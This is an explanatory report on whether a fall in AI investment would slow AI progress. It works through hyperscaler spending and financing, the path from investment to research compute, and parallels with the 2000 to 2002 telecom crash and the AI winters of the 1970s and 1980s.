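# Would an AI investment bust delay advanced AI?

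## How a fall in AI investment could slow AI progress

Artificial intelligence has improved largely because companies have used more and more computing power, or compute, to build it. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, use compute to test ideas, train models and run them for customers. Much of this compute is in data centres owned by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and, in some counts, Oracle.

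For years these firms could pay for their data centres out of what they earned. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the five firms' capital spending, mainly on data centres, chips and power, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025 and should pass $800 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would be the first to exceed their combined operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before capital spending. Lenders and outside investors therefore have to supply a growing share of the money, and they can stop. Here, a bust means a large fall in the money going into AI that lasts a year or more, whatever the cause. The delay is how much later a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the bust.

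The AI boom is already larger, relative to the economy, than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the five firms' capital spending for 2026 at 2.4% of US GDP, against roughly 1.5% at the telecom peak. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI investment will average 3.63% a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with the 2.4% that Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gives for railway investment between 1865 and 1890. The 2026 figure divides worldwide spending, including on things like Amazon's warehouses, by US GDP alone. The projection assumes that developers finish what they have planned, which a bust would prevent. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, counted only US data centres and IT factories up to mid-2025. They found that this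 investment was about 1% of GDP and did not think the boom especially large by historical standards.

### The chain from investors to models

Investment affects AI progress through several steps. Investors fund companies because they expect AI to pay off. The companies spend the money on data centres, which add to the stock of installed compute. Labs use part of that stock for research, which yields better models. A shock to investment has to pass through every step before it slows progress, and most steps can absorb some of it.

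AI investment depends heavily on expectations because current profits do not justify current spending. Wachter and Wachter write that the five big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match their spending. Investors disagree about how likely that is. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, charge AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate and other companies 6.1, so these lenders treat AI companies as about as risky as others. Share prices, however, imply enormous future profits. Either the loans are riskier than lenders think or shareholders expect too much profit. If shareholders became more pessimistic, the companies would not necessarily lose cash immediately, because a company receives money when it issues shares, not when investors later trade them.

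Access to money matters most to companies that spend more than they earn. If every lender and shareholder turned the hyperscalers away, they could still put their operating cash flow into data centres, though that would leave nothing for dividends, share buybacks or acquisitions. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, have much less to fall back on. Van Nieuwerburgh noted that neither of the independent labs OpenAI and Anthropic had a public credit rating in March 2026. They got their compute through agreements with hyperscalers, in effect relying on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

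If money tightened, signed contracts would sustain capital spending for a while. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and those leases start at various dates up to fiscal 2031. A bust would not cancel them, at least while both parties stayed solvent. But leases protect spending on buildings more than spending on computing equipment, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates at about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt campus. Builders put up the shell and the power supply before anyone installs chips, so a company short of cash could honour its lease and leave part of the building empty.

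The next cushion is the compute stock, all the AI computing power installed at a given time. A fall in spending reduces what companies add to the stock but leaves existing chips running. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and that each dollar has historically bought about 30% more AI computing power every year. Suppose companies buy two units in a year, taking the stock from one unit to three, and no chips fail or are retired. If they spend the same amount the next year, better chips give them 2.6 units and the stock reaches 5.6. If they spend half as much, it still reaches 4.3. That is growth of more than 40%, but another year of tripling would have taken the stock to nine.

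Labs could also use a larger share of the existing compute. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab that still had money could therefore keep expanding by taking capacity from other users, even if the world's total stopped growing. It might well pay less for that capacity, since a bust would presumably push down rents. But labs can't increase their share indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow their use a third faster than the total would hold about 80% within five years.

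AI progress depends on research compute, which labs use for training and experiments rather than for serving customers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs took only a small share of research compute at all three. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because they have many plausible ideas and do not know which will work. A lab under financial pressure could cut many of these experiments and still train its next model, but it would have fewer tested ideas for the model after that. It would also have a reason to cut experiments first, because the compute that serves customers brings in revenue.

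Algorithmic progress, which lets a lab get more out of the same chips, could also offset a fall in investment. How much it could do so is one of the main disputes in this subject. Progress could continue on a nearly fixed stock of chips if good ideas come mostly from researchers or from AI systems that do research, but a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too if ideas come mostly from large experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the view that experiments are the bottleneck. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

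### Three ways a bust can start

Share prices, credit and revenue can each go wrong separately, and they hurt different companies.

A valuation correction is a sharp fall in share prices, which may or may not reduce actual spending. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could match much costlier American models, and the chip maker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day. The five hyperscalers nonetheless raised their capital spending by 69% that year, on Wachter and Wachter's figures. Nvidia recovered part of the loss the next day, so this was a mild test, but it shows that a company with large earnings from advertising or cloud services can keep spending after a brief fall in share prices. A lab that funds itself by selling shares must give up more of the company to raise the same amount when its valuation falls. Raising $20 billion takes a tenth of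 the company at a valuation of $200 billion and a fifth at $100 billion, which existing owners may refuse. The S&P 500's fall in November 2026 to 10% below its record is a more serious test, but companies will not report their spending for that quarter until early 2027.

In a credit crunch, lenders refuse loans or charge far more for them, even to sound borrowers. This hits companies that build with borrowed money, and it can do so even when demand for their product is strong. For example, the building and power supply for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion, and a developer typically borrows 70 to 80% of that, say $2 billion. If the lender withdraws that loan, which is about a quarter of the project's total cost, the developer cannot finish and the tenant has nowhere to put $5.6 billion of computing equipment. A rich tenant could fund the construction itself, and a hyperscaler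 often would if it had enough cash left after its own spending.

In a revenue shortfall, customers buy less AI than the companies had planned for. Even companies with plenty of cash can stop building, because they no longer have a reason to. A shortfall would affect the labs quickly, since they commit to compute well before they earn the income to pay for it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, for example, committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Suppose a lab in that position expects its sales to triple, but they grow by only 50%. It falls behind on its cloud bills or renegotiates them, leaving the cloud company with idle capacity, so the cloud company orders fewer chips the following year.

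The lab would also change what it works on. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that once investors demand profits, labs must move people and compute from long-range research to products such as customer service agents, which slows progress towards more general systems. A reader replying to the essay doubted that the labs had much unexploited revenue to chase and thought they would improve profits mainly by slashing research spending, a large part of which is research compute. On either account, the shortfall would reduce research directly, without passing through most of the chain. In the first months of 2026, this danger looked remote for at least one lab. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, according to Epoch AI, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year.

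One trigger tends to set off another. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that if AI earnings disappoint, share prices and debt markets could both correct sharply. A neocloud whose biggest customer misses its sales targets will soon have trouble with its bank too.

### A bust as cause and a bust as signal

A bust delays advanced AI if advanced AI arrives later than it would have without the bust, so the order of events matters a good deal.

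An investment bust delays AI only to the extent that it makes progress slower than it would otherwise have been. If private credit funds lost heavily on loans unrelated to AI and stopped lending to everyone, data centre builders would halt work, labs would get less compute than they had counted on, and models would improve more slowly. The bust would have caused that slowdown, so all of the lost time would count as delay. But a bust could also begin with the labs' next models costing ten times as much to train and hardly improving on the old ones. Customers would see no reason to pay more, investors would sell and spending would collapse. Progress would have been slow in that case even without the bust, which may have slowed it further, and only that further slowing would count as delay. The dates of the crash and of later models can't distinguish the two cases, because in both a financial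 collapse is followed by disappointing AI.

Investment figures alone cannot show whether companies are cutting back because they have lost faith in AI or because they cannot get financing. Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve, write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that a marked slowdown in AI investment could mean that companies have all the infrastructure they need, that they expect lower returns, or that financing has become harder. Wachter and Wachter infer from current investment that firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise to about 2.7 times its present level. Someone who applied the same method to a collapse in spending could mistake a credit crunch for a loss of faith in AI, because their model assumes that financing adjusts without friction. In a credit crunch, firms may have to stop building even if they believe in AI as firmly as ever.

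Evidence from outside the financial markets is more useful for judging whether a technical stall caused a bust, especially evidence on whether models had stopped improving before investment fell. A bust beginning in late 2026 would be hard to blame on a stall, because in July Soto and colleagues described capabilities as advancing rapidly, though most firms' use of AI remained shallow. Models could keep improving while profits fail to arrive, because customers are slow to reorganise their work or because competition drives down prices. Investors would then have been too optimistic about earnings, but the bust would also delay AI progress by cutting compute for a technology that was still advancing.

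### Two opposing intuitions

People who think a bust would matter a great deal point to how closely AI progress has followed spending. Most technologies can keep improving without their budgets multiplying every few years. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and securities in 2017, for example, so a shortage of funds is unlikely to have limited the next iPhone. But frontier AI labs have trained each generation of models on several times more compute than the last, and growth at that rate requires spending to rise every year. On this view, even if a bust only stopped spending from growing, AI progress would slow after a lag, because it has depended on that growth.

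However, a crash might ruin investors without stopping AI progress. New owners could keep running the chips, which they may have bought cheaply. Researchers would remember what they had learned, and the strongest companies would absorb the weakest. Epoch AI regards the growth of compute as the key physical trend behind frontier progress, but sees no reason to expect a "wall" if that growth slows, since labs can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. One commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* went further, arguing that existing hardware and software have enormous untapped capabilities and that frontier work could survive a crash inside profitable technology companies or with state backing.

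How much remains useful after a crash depends on what the money bought. Railway track and buried cable stay useful for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that AI chips have a short economic life and lose value quickly when newer designs appear or the models running on them change, which makes them weaker collateral than assets such as aircraft. Chips sold cheaply after a crash would help their buyers for a few years, but someone would then have to pay to replace them. People who expect AI to keep advancing after a crash are usually thinking of the internet, which kept growing after the telecom and dot-com companies that had paid for it collapsed.

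## The telecom and dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002

The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index peaked on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. Two booms ended during that fall. Dot-com companies, which sold goods and services over the web, had very high share prices but built very little. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to bury fibre-optic cable, which carries data as light, and their boom is the closer parallel to AI. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the telecom boom as it happened, makes the same distinction in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, noting that the dot-coms built some warehouses, but few as large as the data centres companies are building now.

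### The belief that traffic doubled every 100 days

Much of the telecom boom rested on a wrong estimate that network traffic was doubling every 100 days, which implies growth of more than 1,000% a year. A 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi attributed the estimate to the chief scientist of UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated it in April 1998, and analysts, journalists and investors adopted it. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal report, Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the government's versions of the claim. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted fibre capacity as traffic. WorldCom officials denied meaning to mislead anyone and said the number had described their network's capacity.

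Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko's 2000 paper *Internet growth* starts from the end of 1994, when the US government still funded the internet's backbone (its main long-distance links) and knew that it carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months multiplies traffic by 16 each year, so after six years the total would have been about 240 million terabytes a month. Even with 500 million users, a generous count for the time, that is 1.5 megabits per second for each person, day and night. Most people then had modems that managed 28 kilobits per second at best, about a fiftieth as much, and used them for less than an hour a day.

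Odlyzko estimated that traffic had roughly doubled each year since 1997. It really had grown by about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the public, so the famous claim was out of date rather than invented. Most internet providers kept their traffic figures secret, so much of his evidence was circumstantial. SWITCH, the network that connects Swiss universities, did publish its figures. Traffic on its link from the United States grew at a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, after severe congestion, traffic jumped briefly and then went back to growing at its usual rate, so the extra capacity did not create the demand to fill it.

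The builders' second mistake was applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. In a talk, *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimated that the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised each strand's capacity 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while total demand rose about fourfold. Internet traffic rose about 16-fold, but in 1997 it had used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth. Phone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private business lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40% a year.

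Global Crossing, which built a transatlantic cable to compete with the established phone companies, forecast demand correctly and still failed. Odlyzko (2023), who learned of its business plan while consulting on lawsuits after the crash, reports in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that the plan assumed demand would double each year. But the plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They got them easily, and competitors who expected far faster growth flooded the market with capacity. An AI company that forecasts demand correctly could fail in the same way if its rivals overbuild.

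### Borrowed money and vendor financing

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to new competitors, and lenders readily funded them. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre around the world. The industry's debts eventually passed $1 trillion worldwide, according to Columbia University economist Noam (2006).

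Some of the credit came from equipment makers. In vendor financing, a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its customers. Suppose a new phone company with hardly any revenue borrows $100 million from Lucent, then the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, and spends it on Lucent's switches. Lucent reports $100 million in sales, and investors see what looks like strong demand. If the phone company fails, Lucent loses both the money and the customer. Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel made such loans to hundreds of new phone companies that soon went bankrupt, according to an essay in American Affairs, which calls the lending stupid and blames the 1996 law for encouraging it.

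Lucent never recovered from the crash. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* reports that the company's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its staff from 153,000 to 29,800. Lucent spun off whole divisions in those years, so bad loans and lost orders explain only part of the fall.

Vendor financing makes it harder for outsiders to judge a boom, because a supplier's sales then depend partly on how much it is willing to lend its customers. It also spreads the losses when a customer fails. A carrier that went bankrupt in 2001 owing money to its equipment supplier hurt its bank and bondholders, and also the company whose laboratories were designing the next generation of equipment.

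### How far spending fell

Capital spending by publicly traded American telecom carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. A government survey showed a fall of only 7% in 2001, compared with 25% in the company accounts, though Doms thought the survey probably understated the drop. He expected a slow recovery, with spending of a little over $55 billion in 2003, less than half the peak.

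Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to billions of dollars of false accounting. Dreazen reported that most of the long-distance data carriers ended up in bankruptcy court. Level 3 survived with the help of $500 million from a group led by the investor Warren Buffett, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value.

Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in American spending on information technology in 2001, and nearly all of it in 2002. Dot-coms, the companies best remembered from the crash, accounted for only roughly 7% to 13% of the fall over the two years, depending on the method.

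Falling computer prices also offset much of the cut in spending. Businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but computers became 21% cheaper, so the amount of computing equipment they bought fell by only 3.5%. In 2002 they spent 8% more and got 23% more equipment. AI companies have some of the same protection, since each dollar buys more computing power every year. Telecom carriers had less, because the official price of communications equipment fell by only about 4% in 2001, though Doms suspects the true fall was larger.

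### What happened to internet use

Internet traffic kept growing through the crash. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reproduces a series that puts it at 0.9 billion gigabytes in 2000, 2.1 billion in 2001, 4.3 billion in 2002 and 8.2 billion in 2003. Traffic more than doubled in both 2001 and 2002, while carriers were slashing their spending. Growth slowed to between 40% and 60% a year from 2005 to 2010, but a shortage of long-distance capacity can hardly have been the reason, since so much of it was idle.

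Users also paid much less. Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, so capacity that had cost a dollar now cost about 12 cents. Deseret News reported that a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million two years later. By April 2002 prices were at or even below cost, according to findings from the research firm TeleGeography reported in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002), so investors were in effect subsidising internet users.

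Odlyzko argued that the crash hit telecom suppliers, which had depended on an unsustainable burst of investment, but not telecom services. Carriers' total revenue was still rising, and wireless was booming.

The popular view that the crash ruined investors but left the internet unharmed rests on this evidence. That view is right about traffic but less convincing about access, because cheap capacity between cities was no use to customers who could not connect to it. In January 2002, The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* reported that running a few hundred feet of fibre from the street into a building could cost $200,000 or more. The fall in prices had made such connections harder to pay for, because carriers earned much less from each customer they connected. Converge Digest reported an estimate by the glass company Corning that worldwide demand for access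 fibre, which connects individual buildings to the network, fell by about 45% in 2002.

Some homes and offices therefore probably got fast connections later than they would have if the boom had ended more gently. The loss may not have been large, since even during the boom companies put much of their money into long-distance routes and neglected the last few hundred feet to customers. Traffic totals don't reflect this loss, because people who already had connections kept using them more.

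### Why idle fibre was a cushion

According to TeleGeography, only 2.7% of the fibre in the United States was in use by 2002. Some analysts doubted that this was a glut. They said that most routes between major cities were filling up rapidly and that the new carriers had failed because they chased growth at any cost (Fordahl 2002, *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*).

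Carriers deliberately laid much of the unlit fibre, which the industry calls dark fibre, as spare capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explained in about 2003 that the glass is a small part of the cost of a cable route. Most of the money goes on buying the right to cross land and on digging. A carrier that has paid for a trench will sensibly lay a cable with hundreds of strands, and perhaps some empty ducts, rather than dig again in five years. The lasers and electronics needed to light a strand are expensive, but carriers could add them gradually, sometimes one channel at a time.

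So carriers could meet new demand without laying more fibre. TeleGeography estimated that about a tenth of the fibres carried traffic and that those fibres used about a tenth of their channels, so roughly 1% of potential capacity was in use. If traffic doubled every year, the existing fibre had room for more than six years of growth, as long as the spare strands ran where people needed them. Carriers still had to buy equipment, and they continued to invest, spending $49 billion in 2002. But the most expensive part of the work, laying the fibre, was already done, and the people who had paid for it could not undo it.

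Carriers that went through bankruptcy came out with the same cables and far less debt. Dreazen warned that they might now undercut their rivals and push some of them into bankruptcy too, though customers would benefit from the lower prices.

Fibre became obsolete faster than people often assume. In 2002 operators shut down TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, because its capacity was about a twentieth of what a single channel on a new cable could carry. Odlyzko's impression from talking to people in the industry is that much of the fibre laid around 2000 was never used, because better fibre came along. Carriers had often buried four ducts and filled only one, and some later pulled the new fibre through the empty ducts. Odlyzko asked network engineers for hard data on this but had none to offer, so the point is tentative. If it is right, the ducts were the most useful thing the boom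 left behind.

### What happened to optical research

Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and did much of the early work on lasers and fibre optics, belonged to Lucent from 1996. Its research budget fell from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million in 2003, and Lucent closed whole departments, including statistics and economics. The budget fell partly because it was tied to revenue. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), Lucent gave Bell Labs about 1% of its revenue. At that rate, a fall in revenue from $38.3 billion to $8.8 billion would cut research funding from $383 million to $88 million, or by about three-quarters, even if the company kept spending the same share on research.

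The crash was only one cause of the decline. The National Research Council traces it to the 1984 breakup of the Bell phone monopoly, which weakened the system of charges on phone companies that had paid for decades of basic research. The number of researchers at the companies that came out of the monopoly fell from about 1,920 in 1997 to 1,570 in 2001, before the worst of the cuts at Lucent. Noam nonetheless wrote that telecom research and development "withered" after the crash. At a workshop during the slump, senior American researchers proposed filling the gap with a national laboratory of 1,200 researchers, funded with $300 million a year from a tax on the industry, as Research Money reported in *Boosting long-term telecom research subject of new debate as industry crisis lingers*.

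The spare fibre that protected internet users also hurt research by taking away the optical laboratories' customers. A carrier using 1% of its potential capacity has no reason to buy equipment that sends more data through each strand. Laser Focus World reported that few customers were buying the capacity-expanding technologies that companies had promoted during the boom. For example, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone was almost the only customer for systems that used an extra band of light, and it needed them because of an unusual type of fibre in its network.

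Budgets and staff numbers don't show how much later a particular technology arrived. The National Research Council thought in 2006 that the full effect was probably not yet visible, because companies were still drawing on discoveries from earlier decades. It feared that the United States could run out of new ideas within ten years. Traffic then grew almost 15-fold between 2006 and 2014, so either the fear was exaggerated or researchers elsewhere did the work. The harm to Lucent, which had been one of the technology's leaders, is clearer. Lazonick and March write that it came close to bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003 and could not return as an innovative competitor when the industry recovered.

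### What a comparable cushion would require

Fibre protected the internet because there was plenty of spare capacity, bringing it into use was cheap compared with building more, and its most expensive part lasted for decades. AI data centres compare poorly on all three. AI chips were in short supply and their rents were rising in early 2026, so there was no equivalent of the 97% of fibre that was dark. Most of the money for data centres goes on computing equipment, which ages quickly, and less goes on the building and power supply, which last much longer.

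An AI bust could leave the equivalent of an empty duct, a finished building with a power connection and no chips in it. Someone who bought one cheaply could skip years of waiting for construction and electricity. But Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that specialised data centres built in remote places, where land and energy are cheap, would be hard to use for much else. A reader objected that the extra delay from a distant data centre is too short to matter for most uses of AI chatbots, which seems right. The remote buildings would lose much of their usefulness only if people no longer wanted AI.

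Carlotta Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, makes a more basic objection in the same article. Railways and the internet were infrastructure because they gave businesses access to many more customers, and in her view a boom builds the whole network before anyone can use it profitably. AI data centres are production capacity, more like very expensive steel plants. A bankrupt steel plant can keep making steel, but it does not open up new markets for other businesses.

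The comparison also depends on whether we care about people using AI or about AI getting better. Internet users in 2002 mostly wanted more of an existing service, and idle fibre was enough to provide it. After an AI crash, people who only wanted to keep using existing models would be in much the same position. Frontier labs would be in a different position because their demand for compute grows much faster. AI has nothing close to the reserve telecom had, with 99% of capacity unused, and even that would last only about four years if demand tripled annually.

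An AI glut would be better for research than the fibre glut was in one respect, because AI laboratories need spare chips for their experiments, whereas spare fibre replaced the product that optical laboratories were trying to sell. Transformer suggests that a company rich enough to buy chips cheaply after a crash might even speed up its research, an opportunity Bell Labs did not have in 2002.

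## The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s

By the usual account, AI researchers have lost much of their funding twice, first in the mid-1970s and again from about 1987, in periods called AI winters. The telecom crash hurt optical research as a side effect, but in the winters funders cut AI research itself, which should make them more direct evidence of how much a bust slows the field. It is still hard to separate the effect of the cuts from the field's existing problems, because AI had disappointed its sponsors before they cut its funding.

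### The first winter in the United States

In the 1960s most American money for AI came from one office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, which later became DARPA. The office attached few conditions. MIT's Project MAC, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that this left AI vulnerable. The handful of laboratories that did most of the work needed expensive computers and had produced almost nothing that a company would pay for.

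In 1969, amid opposition to the Vietnam War and to military influence over universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to projects with a direct and apparent military use. Haigh dates the rule for ARPA itself to a 1973 law. Because Congress acted for political reasons unrelated to AI, these restrictions are the closest thing in AI's history to an experiment in withdrawing funding.

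DARPA cut AI funding less than the term "AI winter" suggests. The National Research Council found that AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly diminished, though officials wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. Robotics lost funding in the mid-1970s, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers had built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements. Peter Hart, who had worked there, moved on to programs that gave geological advice.

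The number of people interested in AI kept growing. According to Haigh, SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Membership is a better measure of interest than of research, and new student members did not make up for the loss of a robotics team. But Haigh is surely right that the leaders of the best-funded laboratories, who gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, made the 1970s sound worse than they were for everyone else.

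### The Lighthill report and the British cuts

The British cuts began with a quarrel at the University of Edinburgh, the country's main centre for AI. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research there, wanted to build intelligent robots, while other senior members wanted to use computers to study the mind. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the Science Research Council, the laboratory's main sponsor, heard about the dispute and asked Sir James Lighthill, a distinguished Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to review the whole field.

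In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his review was supposed to be independent. Haigh goes further, writing that the review's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill later said the work took 39 days, and he charged £491.40 for it.

His survey appeared in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report*, with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill thought that practical automation and computer models of the brain had made respectable progress, though less than people had promised. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect them. He called this work "building robots", and it included general programs for solving problems and using language. He argued that without it, AI was hardly a single field.

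Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets bigger. A robot that can choose among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had given them detailed knowledge of a narrow problem. The Stanford researcher John McCarthy objected in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That is true, but the field had not solved it.

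British AI research continued after the report, although popular accounts say the report led to its complete dismantling. Howe, who later led the Edinburgh department for 19 years, says the university reviewed its own AI work in 1974, kept it, merged most of it into a single department and gave Michie a separate unit. In July 1979 a minister told Parliament that the research council regularly assessed its support for AI and had begun reviewing the part relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). So the council was still funding AI, but the Edinburgh department was small, with four academic staff before the government's Alvey programme, launched in 1983, helped it grow to 15.

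That small department did influential work. David Warren designed a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, that strongly influenced Japan's national computing project in the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, trained in AI at Edinburgh in the 1970s. Still, Howe says that the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for a decade. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but Agar reports that in 1982 Needham co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

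### DARPA's withdrawal from speech recognition

In 1971 DARPA began a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech, at $3 million a year for five years, with a second five years planned. The official in charge wanted systems that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers reduced the target to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people about a restricted subject. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems. DARPA's managers and the researchers argued over the results, some concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA refused to pay for the second five years. According to some accounts, DARPA cancelled the contract in 1974, but the National Research Council describes a programme that ran for its full five years. DARPA did not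 return to speech research on a large scale until 1984.

IBM kept working on speech recognition in the meantime because it hoped the technology would sell mainframes, as Haigh explains in another essay, *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). Its researchers gave up on writing grammar rules and instead used a large collection of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another. They used those probabilities to choose between words that sound alike. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence.

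Some of the ideas DARPA had paid for also survived at IBM. James and Janet Baker had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA programme, and they joined IBM in 1975. The program they wrote there took roughly an hour to decode a sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary. To keep up with a sentence that takes five seconds to say, a computer would have had to run about 700 times faster, which takes about 19 years if speeds double every two years. The Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, launched software that could transcribe continuous speech on a personal computer in 1997, about 20 years after their work at IBM. The calculation is rough, since the later software used better methods and a far larger vocabulary, but it suggests that slow computers delayed speech recognition more than the loss of grants did.

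### Expert systems and the Lisp machine collapse

The boom of the 1980s grew out of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out how to configure the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that XCON started with 480 rules and that DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Startups and corporate AI departments multiplied, and by 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI.

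Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the language that most American AI researchers used. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp as well or better. Buyers switched, and within about a year the Lisp machine industry, worth half a billion dollars, had collapsed. Researchers could do the same work on the cheaper machines, so the collapse did not reduce their computing power.

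The software market failed for a different reason. Companies found that a program meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. But North American sales of expert systems were still about $250 million a year in 1997, and programmers kept writing rule-based software under names such as business logic.

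Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, and startups close to universities sold both at about the same time. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived. A general shortage of money for risky software would have hurt them too, so expert systems more likely declined because they were not useful enough to justify their upkeep.

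### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme. About 60% of the money was for industry. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Politicians supported the spending largely because they feared Japan, which had begun its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and converse.

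DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, but federal funding for AI did not fall the next year. The National Research Council gives these figures, in millions of dollars, with Strategic Computing included:

| Year | DARPA, basic research | Other agencies, basic research | All agencies, applied research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 61.5 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 29 | 94 | 157.1 |
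| 1986 | 41 | 40.5 | 170.5 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 41.5 | 171.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 50 | 188 | 274 |

DARPA cut its basic research by 18% in 1988, but other agencies spent enough to bring the government total to a record. Government spending was therefore still rising after the commercial market for AI had begun to collapse. The figures end in 1988, so they omit later cuts. DARPA's information sciences budget, which funded basic AI research among other things, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

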